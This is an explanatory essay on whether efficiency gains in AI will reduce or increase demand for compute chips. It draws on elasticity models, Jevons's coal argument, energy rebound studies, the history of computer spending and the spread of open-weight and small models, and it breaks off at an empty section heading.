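# Whether AI compute demand is capped by a fixed capability need or grows with returns to capability

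## What the disagreement is about

AI companies run their models on specialised chips in large data centres, and their spending on both has grown for more than a decade. Over the same period, researchers have kept finding ways to get the same results from less computing. The question is whether buyers end up wanting fewer chips, about as many, or more when a given level of ability takes less computing.

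Suppose a company keeps 100 chips busy on one task, such as checking contracts for errors, and a new method does the same work equally well with 25. If the company wants nothing beyond that task, 75 chips sit idle and it has no reason to order more. If a better model would bring in more money, the company can keep all 100 running and use a model that would have needed 400 chips under the old method. It could also check four times as many contracts, if customers have that many. How many chips the company uses therefore depends on what the extra ability or volume is worth to whoever pays for it.

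On the fixed-need view, users want a certain level of capability and gain little from more. On the growing-returns view, more capable models keep earning enough to justify putting every efficiency saving into building them.

### Compute and its three uses

"Compute" means both the computing work that AI chips do and the chip capacity that does it. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at nearly a thousand trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Because chips differ, Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles much of the public data on compute, converts them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Its *AI Chip Sales* database counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each can do about 2.3 times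 as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. The conversion uses rated specifications, and performance in a working data centre can differ.

A training run is the computation that produces one finished model. Before that run, AI companies use compute for experiments, which include trials of new ideas at various scales and models they never release. Running a finished model to answer users' requests, which is called inference, also takes compute.

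AI developers spend a small part of their development budget on final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with 9.6% of that going to final training runs. It puts the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. These estimates have wide error margins because they depend on assumptions about chip rents and how heavily the chips were used. A method that cut the cost of final runs by three-quarters would have saved OpenAI only about 7% of that year's development compute bill, unless it also made experiments cheaper.

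### Where efficiency gains come from

An efficiency gain lets a company reach the same capability with less compute. A 4x gain, for example, means a quarter of the compute. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this a "compute multiplier" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He reports that every leading lab regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes one of about 2x, and once in a while one of about 10x. Four 1.2x gains, if they work together, make slightly more than 2x.

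Some gains come from algorithms, meaning the design of the model and the procedure for training it. In a "mixture of experts" design, only part of the model processes each piece of text. Other gains come from data. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the output of a stronger one. Serving software, which manages how a finished model runs on its chips, can reduce computation by storing intermediate results for reuse.

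Chips have also improved. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that an H100 cost six times as much at its release in 2022 as Nvidia's P100 had in 2016, but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. A better chip makes each operation cheaper without changing the number of operations needed. A company buying new equipment may not care whether its savings come from better chips or better algorithms, but the owner of old equipment should, because a better algorithm makes the old chips more productive, while a better chip improves only competitors' equipment.

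Early in 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by about 3x a year, but stressed that the figure was uncertain. The estimate covers pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. Amodei guessed that the yearly gain was about 4x. At 3x a year, a job that takes 100 chips today would take about 33 after one year and fewer than four after three. The drop from 100 chips to 25 in the contract-checking example therefore represents roughly fifteen months of ordinary progress.

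### Effective compute and stranding

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency with which a company uses it. After a 4x gain, 100 chips supply as much effective compute as 400 did before. To find how many chips a buyer wants, divide the effective compute wanted by the efficiency:

| Effective compute wanted after a 4x gain (100 before) | Chips needed (100 before) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 25 |
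| 200 | 50 |
| 400 | 100 |
| 800 | 200 |

In the case of 200, the buyer wants twice as much effective compute as before, but demand for chips still halves. The growing-returns view therefore holds only if the effective compute people want grows at least as fast as efficiency does, and a desire for better AI doesn't guarantee that.

Counting chips, or even their rated operations, can also understate how fast supply is growing. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6× in the year, while its capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6×. The index used to measure that capacity also accounts for the chips' memory and the links between them.

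Equipment is stranded when it earns too little over its useful life to repay what its owner invested in it, which can happen even if it is never idle. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. On the simplifying assumption that everything in it lasts five years, the owner needs about $8.5 billion a year to break even. If falling rents cut the site's revenue to $3 billion a year, the owner would still run it at full capacity, because that easily covers the operating costs, but would recover little more than a quarter of the investment. A full data centre is therefore weak evidence against stranding, and the rent each chip earns is a better guide.

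### How the question became public

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, brought this question to the attention of stock-market investors as well as specialists. Its V3 model, released about a month earlier, had matched or beaten Meta's large Llama 3 405B model, and Epoch AI estimated that V3 used about one-tenth of the training compute of comparable models. DeepSeek then drew worldwide attention with R1, which was built on V3 and trained further to reason step by step. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The loss of almost $600 billion in market value was the largest ever for a US company in one day, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Fortune (2025) reported a fall of more than 19% at Broadcom, another chip company. Much of the commentary focused on DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million for training V3. Amodei accepted the figure but pointed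 out that it covered one training run and none of the research behind it, and that DeepSeek reportedly owned chips worth about $1 billion. He thought V3 was at best on the existing trend of falling costs, and he found the drop in Nvidia's shares baffling.

### The two views at their strongest

The fixed-need view starts from the fact that many tasks have a point at which the result is good enough. Once a model sorts invoices without mistakes, customers won't pay extra for a more capable one that sorts them no better. While new users are still arriving, cheaper AI can attract enough of them to keep the chips in use. Once nearly everyone who wants such a model has one, halving the compute needed per task roughly halves total compute use. There is a precedent in ordinary computing, where US spending on computers rose to about 1% of GDP by 2000 and then shrank relative to the economy.

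Those who expect growing returns reply that the list of tasks is not fixed. A more capable model can do work that its predecessor could not, and some of that work is worth far more than sorting invoices, up to the wages of the people who now do it. A lab that kept its savings from efficiency gains would be selling last year's model against competitors who had spent theirs on a better one. Amodei says that labs put the whole gain into smarter models, limited only by their financial resources.

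The two camps disagree about total demand for compute, and specifically about whether valuable new uses will arrive quickly enough to absorb the compute that efficiency frees in the old ones. Both accept that any given capability gets cheaper every year. Both could also be right about different products, with demand levelling off for routine chatbots while it climbs for agents that write software, or right at different times. In 2025 Epoch AI favoured the growing-returns view but still treated eventual saturation as a real possibility, which AI would escape only by opening up a much larger market, such as the automation of labour.

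### How much is at stake

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put 2026 capital spending by the hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies) at nearly $700 billion, some of it for future capacity such as data centre leases and power contracts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put AI capital spending by all companies at a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

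Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported in August that the biggest sites held the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Those figures imply a world total of about 44 million, but only loosely, because the 12 million includes sites still under construction. Epoch AI estimates that the chips in operation at the end of 2025 amounted to between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024.

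Rapid growth in effective compute makes the fixed-need view more threatening to investors. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If efficiency also tripled, effective compute grew about ninefold that year. This is a rough figure, because the threefold efficiency estimate comes from pre-training and may not apply to every use. But at anything near that rate, supply would far outpace even a need that doubled every year.

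The frontier labs, which build the most capable models, are only part of the market. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to work such as recommending videos and advertisements, generating images, and running models from smaller developers. Even if every frontier lab used every gain to build better models, total demand would still depend partly on customers with different needs.

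### What each view has to assume

Four assumptions separate the two views, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

1. The value of capability keeps rising. If it levels off, labs have little reason to turn savings into better models. The level that matters is the one at which customers stop paying more, which may lie well below the level at which models stop improving.

2. Efficiency gains work at the largest scale. A technique that makes last year's model cheap to copy widens access to it, but gives the leading labs no reason to train anything bigger. A technique that also improves the largest training runs does give them one.

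3. Labs can finance the spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The largest labs' plans run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's case that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The cloud companies that build much of the capacity have less room than they had, however: in June Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

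4. Users buy more when prices fall, and enough more to matter. Axios reported in April 2026 that usage was growing faster than the cost of compute was falling, so that total spending kept climbing, a pattern that economists call the Jevons paradox. Had usage only doubled while prices fell by three-quarters, customers would have been spending half as much as before, and the labs would have had less money coming in to pay for the next model.

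## How an efficiency gain changes the amount of compute a buyer wants

A 4x efficiency gain cuts the price of effective compute by three-quarters. The number of chips a buyer then wants depends on how much more effective compute it buys at the lower price.

Economists measure how buyers respond to a price change with the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. A price cut raises total spending if the elasticity is above 1, because the extra purchases outweigh the lower price, and reduces it if the elasticity is below 1. The percentages compound over a large change, so at an elasticity of exactly 1, a 75% price cut quadruples the quantity bought and leaves spending unchanged.

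Let C be the compute a buyer pays for, p the price of a unit of compute, and E the efficiency with which the buyer uses it. Effective compute is X = EC, and a unit of it costs p/E. If the elasticity has the same value ε at every price, then

X = k(p/E)^(−ε)

where k is a constant that sets the size of the market. Dividing both sides by E gives the compute itself:

C = k p^(−ε) E^(ε−1)

An efficiency gain raises compute demand if ε is above 1, leaves it unchanged if ε equals 1, and lowers it if ε is below 1. A 4x gain multiplies demand by 4^(ε−1), so demand halves when ε is 0.5 and doubles when ε is 1.5.

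Cheaper chips lower p instead of raising E. The buyer's total spending, pC, depends only on the ratio p/E, so a fourfold fall in the price of compute changes spending by the same amount as a 4x software gain. At an elasticity of 0.5, both halve spending, but buyers purchase half as much compute after the software gain and twice as much after the price fall.

### Where the elasticity comes from

An elasticity only summarises behaviour. To see why a buyer would have a high or a low one, write v(X) for what effective compute is worth to it, and suppose it picks the X that makes value minus cost, v(X) − (p/E)X, as large as possible. It goes on buying until one more unit is worth just what it costs:

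v′(X) = p/E

Multiplying both sides by X gives X·v′(X) = pC. The right-hand side is the compute bill, and the left-hand side is a hundred times the value of one percent more effective compute. So at the buyer's best choice, one percent more effective compute is worth one percent of the bill.

A gain in efficiency moves the buyer to a larger X. If one percent more X is worth more there than it was before, the buyer spends more and, at an unchanged chip price, buys more chips. If it is worth less, the buyer spends less and buys fewer chips. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't make compute demand fall, because each extra unit of X can be worth less than the one before it while each extra percent is worth as much or more.

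A buyer with a fixed target, such as enough effective compute to check all its contracts, has no use for more. It buys that amount at any price that keeps the work worth paying for, so its elasticity is 0 and the compute it needs falls as 1/E.

In a gentler version, value rises towards a ceiling V, as in v(X) = V(1 − X^(−s)), where s sets how fast value approaches the ceiling. At s = 1, each tenfold increase in effective compute closes nine-tenths of the remaining gap. Solving for the best X gives an elasticity of 1/(1+s), which is always below 1.

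This buyer would like better AI, but it cuts back on compute because the extra capability would be worth less than it costs. Suppose the ceiling is $100 million a year, s is 1, and a unit of effective compute costs $1 million. The buyer takes 10 units and gets $90 million of value. After a 4x efficiency gain, a unit costs $250,000 and the buyer takes 20, which use as much compute as 5 units did before. Value rises to $95 million. If the buyer had kept all its compute, it would have had 40 effective units, but the last 20 would have added only $2.5 million of value at a cost of $5 million.

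The effect of an efficiency gain depends as much on how quickly value levels off as on whether it does. At s = 0.1, value is still capped, but each tenfold increase closes only about a fifth of the gap to the ceiling. The elasticity is then 0.91, and a 4x efficiency gain reduces the compute a buyer wants by only 12%. An eventual limit to the value of AI therefore doesn't imply a collapse in chip orders.

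An elasticity of 1 divides buyers who spend more on compute after an efficiency gain from those who spend less. A buyer has this elasticity when value rises by a constant amount b with every tenfold increase in effective compute, so that v(X) = b·log₁₀X. One percent more effective compute is then worth the same at any scale, and the buyer's best level of spending is always b/ln 10, or about 43% of b. A buyer that gains $100 million per tenfold increase therefore spends about $43 million on compute both before and after the efficiency gain.

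If every tenfold increase in X multiplies value by a number m between 1 and 10, then v(X) is proportional to X^a, with a = log₁₀m, and the elasticity is 1/(1−a), which is above 1. The buyer always spends the fraction a of its value on compute, which is 30% if m is 2. In that case, a 4x efficiency gain on the same chips raises value by about half, so the unchanged bill is only 20% of value. The buyer then expands until the bill is back at 30%, when it has 1.8 times as much compute as it started with.

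These are the results of a 4x gain, with the amounts before the gain set to 1:

| How value depends on effective compute | Elasticity ε | Effective compute after the gain | Compute after the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Levels off, s = 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Constant amount per tenfold | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Doubles per tenfold (m = 2) | 1.43 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| Triples per tenfold (m = 3) | 1.91 | 14 | 3.5 |
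| Buyer still at its budget limit | set by the budget | 4 | 1 |

The increase grows steeply at higher values of m. At m = 5, the buyer wants 25 times as much compute after the gain, which no chip maker could deliver soon. At m = 10, value is proportional to effective compute, so if one unit is worth its price to the buyer, every unit is. Above 10, each unit is worth more than the last. In both cases, no finite amount is best, and spending depends on how much money the buyer can raise.

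This model is illustrative. Its value functions are simple shapes that aren't fitted to data on AI buyers, and a real buyer could move from one row to another. For example, value might double with each tenfold increase in effective compute for several years and then flatten, which would take the elasticity from 1.43 to below 1. Measurements of related markets don't settle whether the elasticity is above 1 either. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) collects elasticities for rented cloud computers from other studies, and they range from about 0.5 to 1.2.

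### A buyer at its spending limit

Suppose a lab can raise $10 billion a year for compute and would spend more if it could. A 4x efficiency gain doesn't change how much it can raise, so it still spends $10 billion on the same number of chips and gets four times the effective compute from them.

An efficiency gain doesn't change this lab's chip orders, or those of a lab whose value rises by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute, so the two look the same from outside. New funding would distinguish them, because the lab at its spending limit would buy more chips and the other would not.

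A spending limit can also hide falling demand for a while. Suppose a buyer whose value levels off with s = 1 wants 150 chips but can afford only 100. A 2x efficiency gain lowers the number it wants to 106, so it still buys 100. A second 2x gain lowers that number to 75, so its purchases fall by a quarter. The steady purchases after the first gain were therefore no evidence that purchases would hold after the second.

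### What the model leaves out

The table keeps the price of compute fixed. That is reasonable for one buyer among many, but if every buyer cuts back at once, chip owners will lower their rents until all the chips are taken. With a fixed stock of chips and identical buyers, the same number of chips stay in use and only the rent changes. A 4x gain cuts the rent of a chip by three-quarters for value that levels off with s = 1, and raises it by about half for m = 2.

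The model also omits time. Buyers need months or years to find uses for cheaper AI, so the response in the first quarter after a price cut can be much smaller than the eventual one. A buyer who expects another large gain next year may also delay a purchase. In addition, v(X) can shift, as when a new product makes the same effective compute worth more. A rise in spending over several years reflects both such shifts and the response to efficiency, which are hard to separate.

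Competition can make a single lab's returns to capability steeper than its customers' needs would suggest. A slightly better model may be worth billions to the lab that builds it if it takes customers from a rival, even when customers as a group would have paid no more for it. Each lab then buys compute as if it were in the lower half of the table, even though the labs' total revenue barely changes.

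The model's most important limitation for total demand is that it covers only one product. Suppose that of 100 chips, 80 do fixed-target work and 20 do work whose value doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. After one 4x efficiency gain, demand for the first group falls from 80 chips to 20 and demand for the second rises from 20 to 36, so the total falls from 100 to 56. The total is 71 after a second gain and 121 after a third. If efficiency improves 3x a year, three such gains take a little under four years. A chip owner could therefore go through a deep slump even if the growing-returns view turns out to be right, because the growing part of the market started small.

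### Jevons and coal

The best-known argument for an elasticity above 1 concerns coal. Jevons (1865) argued in *The Coal Question* that using coal more efficiently had increased its consumption. Some Britons hoped that better engines and furnaces would make the country's coal last longer, which he called "a confusion of ideas".

Jevons used blast furnaces to explain how efficiency can increase total consumption. When a furnace needs less coal per ton of iron, the trade becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of iron falls, customers buy more, and eventually the larger number of furnaces burns more coal than before. He reported that in Scotland the coal needed per ton of iron had fallen to less than a third of its former amount while total coal use had risen tenfold, so iron output must have risen more than thirtyfold. If efficiency had been the only cause, the elasticity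 would have been around 3. But Britain was also building railways in those decades, which would have greatly increased demand for iron anyway, so the true figure was surely lower.

Jevons excluded household fires from his argument. They took about a third of all the coal used, and he thought that coal saved there would mostly stay in the ground. This resembles the fixed-need view of AI, because a family has no reason to burn more coal once the room is warm enough.

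An efficiency gain can also bring in new buyers, which the one-buyer model cannot show. Jevons gives an example in his history of the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Better engines then made it worthwhile to drain mines that their owners had abandoned. Each mine owner needed to pump out only a fixed amount of water, but total demand for coal grew because each improvement brought in owners for whom pumping had been too expensive.

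The same can happen with AI. If a 75% fall in the cost of a task makes it worth doing for four times as many customers, total compute stays the same. The market then has an elasticity of 1, even though each customer has an elasticity of 0. Evidence that individual users have fixed needs therefore doesn't show that the market does, at least until there are no new users left to gain.

### What energy economists found

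Energy economists study Jevons's question by measuring the "rebound", the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels. *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* (Stern, 2020) defines it as one minus the ratio of actual to potential savings. A rebound of 0% means the whole saving is achieved, 100% means none of it is, and anything above 100% is "backfire", the outcome Jevons predicted.

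For small efficiency gains, the rebound equals the elasticity. Stern's formula for rebound is one plus the percentage change in energy use for each 1% rise in efficiency, which in the notation above is 1 + (ε − 1), or ε. The two differ for large gains. In the s = 1 row of the table, a 4x gain could have saved 75% of the compute but saves only 50%, so the rebound is one third while the elasticity is one half. For gains of any size, compute use rises when the elasticity is above 1, which is also when the rebound is above 100%.

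People with more economical cars drive somewhat more, but not nearly enough to use up the fuel they save. *The rebound effect in road transport*, an OECD paper, pooled 1,138 estimates from 76 studies and found an average direct rebound of about 12% in the short run and 32% in the long run. If demand for effective compute had an elasticity of 0.32, a 4x efficiency gain would cut the amount of compute a buyer wants by about 60%.

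Those estimates count only the extra driving. A household that saves on petrol spends the money on something else, which also takes energy to make, and cheaper energy services can raise output throughout the economy. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies that try to count all of these effects, and concluded that rebound may take back more than half of the expected savings. Even then, energy use usually ends up lower than it would have been without the gain.

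Individual results vary widely. For the same 5% efficiency gain in all industries, one simulation estimated a rebound of about 30% in the United Kingdom and another estimated one above 130% in Scotland. Brockway and colleagues attribute most of the gap to electricity exports. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so if its production became cheaper, it could sell much more there, while the UK as a whole exports little. The results also depend heavily on how easily modellers assume firms can replace other inputs with energy, and measurements of this conflict.

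Some evidence comes close to supporting Jevons's view. Stern reports two US studies that estimate economy-wide rebound at about 100%, though he thinks it is easy to question whether either isolated a true efficiency gain. He also cites a finding that people spent a constant share of GDP on lighting over three centuries while lamps became vastly more efficient. If rising incomes alone explain the growth in spending, and efficiency explains the whole fall in the price of light, the rebound is 100%, as in the table's constant-amount row.

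Energy is an imperfect guide to compute and could overstate or understate the rebound. Nearly everything a household buys takes energy to make, but only a little of it takes AI compute, so the indirect part of the rebound should be smaller for compute. Most of the simulations that Brockway and colleagues reviewed looked at gains of 10% or less, which give little information about how buyers would respond to a threefold saving every year. A saving that large might make a new industry possible, which a 5% saving on electricity rarely does.

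### Substitutes and complements

In 2025, DeepSeek's models prompted debate about whether efficiency gains would reduce demand for compute. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expected demand to grow, citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use. Epoch AI also expected demand to grow but thought the analogy was a poor argument, because energy use usually falls when efficiency improves, and even if it didn't, AI might not behave like energy. More efficient use of water has often increased total use, but more economical cars have mostly saved fuel.

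Epoch AI proposed asking about the elasticity of substitution instead, which measures how readily buyers switch between AI and other spending, above all on human work, when relative prices change. If it is above 1, AI is a "gross substitute" for the rest of the economy, and as AI gets cheaper, buyers shift towards it enough to raise its share of total spending. If it is below 1, AI is a "gross complement" and its share falls as it gets cheaper.

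In software development, for example, if an AI system can take over a whole project, a fall in its price lets a company move money from salaries to compute, and the compute bill can grow as long as there are more projects to hand over. If the system only writes drafts that people must review, the reviewers soon become the main expense as drafts get cheaper. Further price cuts then save a little money and lead to few extra projects.

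A product can switch between being a gross substitute and a gross complement. The economist William Nordhaus, whose figures Epoch AI uses, found that the cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Epoch AI interprets the rise and later decline in computers' share of US GDP as a sign that computing began as a gross substitute and became a gross complement, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. An elasticity measured while a market is growing may therefore predict demand poorly once the market matures.

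Epoch AI's test concerns the *share* of spending that goes to AI, which differs slightly from the *amount* of compute used. Stern gives a formula that connects the two. In a simple model with one output and other inputs held fixed, the short-run rebound is σ/(1 − S), where σ is the elasticity of substitution and S is energy's share of total costs. If the same formula holds for compute, the amount used rises with efficiency whenever σ is greater than 1 − S. This threshold is below 1 because a cheaper input also lets the economy produce more. With AI compute near 1% of costs, the threshold is 0.99 and the distinction hardly matters. If compute ever made up 30% of costs, a σ between 0.7 and 1 would make total use rise even as AI's share of spending fell.

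Jevons's paradox is an outcome, ε above 1, and substitution is one possible cause of it, so the choice between the two terms is partly a matter of vocabulary. Epoch AI's version is more useful because one can check whether AI can do a job in place of what the buyer pays for now, or only part of a job that still needs everything else.

### A Jevons paradox built into AI agents

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) argues for a "structural Jevons paradox" specific to AI. The buyers in this argument are companies that build agents and pay for models by the token, the small unit of text that AI companies bill for. When tokens get cheaper, these companies sell more of their service, which is the ordinary response, but they also redesign it in ways that use more tokens per task. An agent that used to answer at once now reasons through more steps, keeps more material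 in memory and calls on more tools.

The elasticity of token demand is the sum of those two effects. If a 1% price cut raises the number of tasks by 0.5% and the tokens used per task by 0.7%, total token use rises by about 1.2%. Spending on tokens therefore goes up, although neither response alone would have raised it. In the coal example, by contrast, each furnace burned less than before, and growth came only from having more furnaces.

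In their introduction, Zhang and Zhang promise a proof that demand is highly elastic "under general conditions", but their proposition is weaker. It states that spending rises if the redesign effect is large enough to bring the total elasticity above 1, which nearly restates what they need to show. They treat the size of the effect as an empirical question but do not measure it. Their reported elasticity of 1.42 comes from a simulation in which they halve the price of tokens and let model companies respond.

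That 1.42 is also an elasticity for tokens, so its effect on compute depends on why the price fell. If the price halved, buyers would use about 2.7 times as many tokens. If it halved because each token needed half the compute, total compute would rise by about a third. If it halved because sellers accepted lower profits, compute per token would not change, and total compute would rise about 2.7-fold.

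Much of the result depends on the model's assumption that making an agent more complex always adds to output, though with diminishing returns. Buyers therefore always have a reason to use more tokens as they get cheaper. If the benefit of extra steps instead approached a ceiling, as in the s = 1 row of the table, the elasticity in the same model would fall towards 0.5 as tokens became very cheap, and further efficiency gains would reduce the compute that agents use. Redesigning agents can raise demand a lot, but how far depends on whether longer chains of reasoning keep producing work that somebody will pay for.

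## Why the need for capability might be fixed

The fixed-need view combines three claims, which people often treat as one:

1. Each task has a level beyond which extra capability adds nothing.
2. Most of the tasks that customers pay for today are already at that level.
3. Few valuable new tasks open up above it.

The need for capability stops growing only if three claims are true: tasks have a ceiling above which a better model adds no value, current models have reached it in everything they do now, and there is no valuable work left that models can't yet do. If models are still below the ceiling in a task, customers will still pay for better ones. If they have reached it in all their current work, a lab can still earn money from work that no model can do yet. Even if all three claims are true, total compute can still rise while new customers are arriving.

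Single tasks plausibly have a ceiling on how much capability is worth buying. Suppose a company checks 10,000 contracts a year, its model misses a serious error in 1% of them, and each miss costs $10,000. Mistakes then cost $1 million a year. A model that misses a tenth as many saves $900,000 a year, and the next two tenfold improvements save a further $90,000 and $9,000. If each improvement takes ten times as much effective compute, this company is the buyer in the s = 1 row of the earlier table, and it will soon prefer a cheaper model to a better one. The ceiling is higher when mistakes cost more. If each miss cost $1 million, the third improvement would still save $900,000 a year.

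### Computers after 2000

All three claims came true in ordinary computing, which is the main precedent. Investment in it rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US GDP in 2000, while the price of computation collapsed. Investment fell after the dot-com crash, and by early 2025 Epoch AI put computing hardware at about 0.6% of GDP. To show how such a market saturates, Epoch AI uses the example of mobile phones, where a second phone adds little because its owner can use only one at a time.

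Computers kept improving after 2000, but that wasn't enough to keep their share of the economy growing. Nothing in the earlier trend suggested that this growth would stop. An analyst in 1999 had forty years of data in which spending on computing rose as computing got cheaper. That record was several times as long as the one now available for AI.

Spending can rise even as its share of GDP falls. US GDP was about $10 trillion in 2000 and $29 trillion in 2024, so spending went from roughly $100 billion to roughly $175 billion. But prices in general rose by about 60% in that time, so real spending grew by only about a tenth. If AI took the same path, spending on compute wouldn't collapse, but it would fall far short of what an industry expanding at today's pace needs.

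### When a product outruns its buyers

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen argued that if a product improves faster than customers can make use of the improvement, it eventually offers more than most of them need. He called this performance oversupply. Buyers then stop paying for extra performance and choose on reliability, then convenience, and finally price.

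His main example was the disk drive. In the late 1980s, makers of desktop computers could buy 5.25-inch drives or newer 3.5-inch drives that held less. They wanted to build smaller computers, so they switched to the 3.5-inch drives once those held enough for a desktop, even though each megabyte cost more. Similarly, a customer whose AI model already does the job should pass over a more capable model for one that is faster, cheaper or able to run on the customer's own machines.

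Oversupply seems quite likely in AI, because models improve within months and most organisations take years to change how they work. But in Christensen's account, customers' needs also grow, only more slowly. Desktop buyers in 1988 had more storage than they could use. Ten years after the switch to small drives, ordinary desktops came with dozens of times as much, and people filled it with photographs, music and bigger programs. Anyone who had assumed in 1988 that buyers' needs were fixed would have badly underestimated the market for storage.

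### How fast the best models become cheap

A customer who needs only a fixed level of capability can get it for much less after a short wait. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied widely by task. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits, so the compute needed for the work may have fallen by less than the price.

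Open-weight models add to the pressure because their developers publish the parameters, so any company with enough chips can run them and compete on price. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it still led the open models, and its lag had grown to 93 days. Several flagship open models since 2024 were two to six months behind at launch.

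Other methods give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months for January to May 2026, or six if the open model's best-estimate score must be strictly higher than the closed model's. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train for. The lag also varies by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for cybersecurity than Epoch AI's overall average. All these comparisons leave out models that the labs have built but not released.

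Even if open models trail the frontier by ten months, a buyer with fixed needs wouldn't have to pay frontier prices for long. But the lag measures how soon customers could settle for an open model, and is weak evidence of how many will. In a comparison by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, open models passed GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched GPT-4o that December. If GPT-4o's level had been enough for most customers, the market for anything more expensive should have shrunk in 2025 and 2026. Instead, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, according to YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026).

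The level that counts as good enough has since risen to a day's work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) considers either an open or a closed model sufficient for tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and says closed models can handle tasks of eight to twelve hours about four months before open ones can. These thresholds are generous to both, because they are based on the length of task that a model completes half the time. A business that needs the work done properly 95% of the time still has reason to pay for a better model. Mozilla also observes that the gap between open and closed models resets with every release cycle.

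### Small models inside agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a 2025 position paper by Nvidia researchers, argues that much of the work AI agents do doesn't need a large model. An agent breaks a job into many narrow steps, such as reading a command, filling in a form or calling a program in a fixed format. The paper counts a model as small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

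The paper also explains how to convert an existing agent to use small models. The developer records the agent's calls to the large model, groups them by type, and trains a small model on each common type. Usually 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough for each type. The large model handles the remaining calls. For three open-source agents, the researchers estimated that small models could reliably take over 40%, 60% and 70% of the calls. They based these estimates on their judgment of what each agent does, and did not build the converted versions.

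Suppose every call takes the same compute on the large model, and a small model needs one-twentieth as much. Moving 60% of the calls to the small model then cuts the agent's compute use by 57%. The large model accounts for 93% of what is left, so making the small model more efficient could save at most another 3% of the original compute. The agent's demand for compute then depends mostly on how many hard steps it takes and how good a model those steps need. The 57% saving would be smaller if the hard calls are longer than the easy ones, which seems likely.

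The researchers take two objections seriously. The first is that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on narrow tasks. They reply that a small model can be good enough after training on the task itself. The second is that one general model may be cheaper to run, because a data centre that serves it to everybody can keep its chips busy, while a specialised model may sit idle between requests. They think either could turn out cheaper. A later survey, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, also recommends small models as the default, with large ones for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgements and multi-step reasoning.

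### The move to cheap models in 2026

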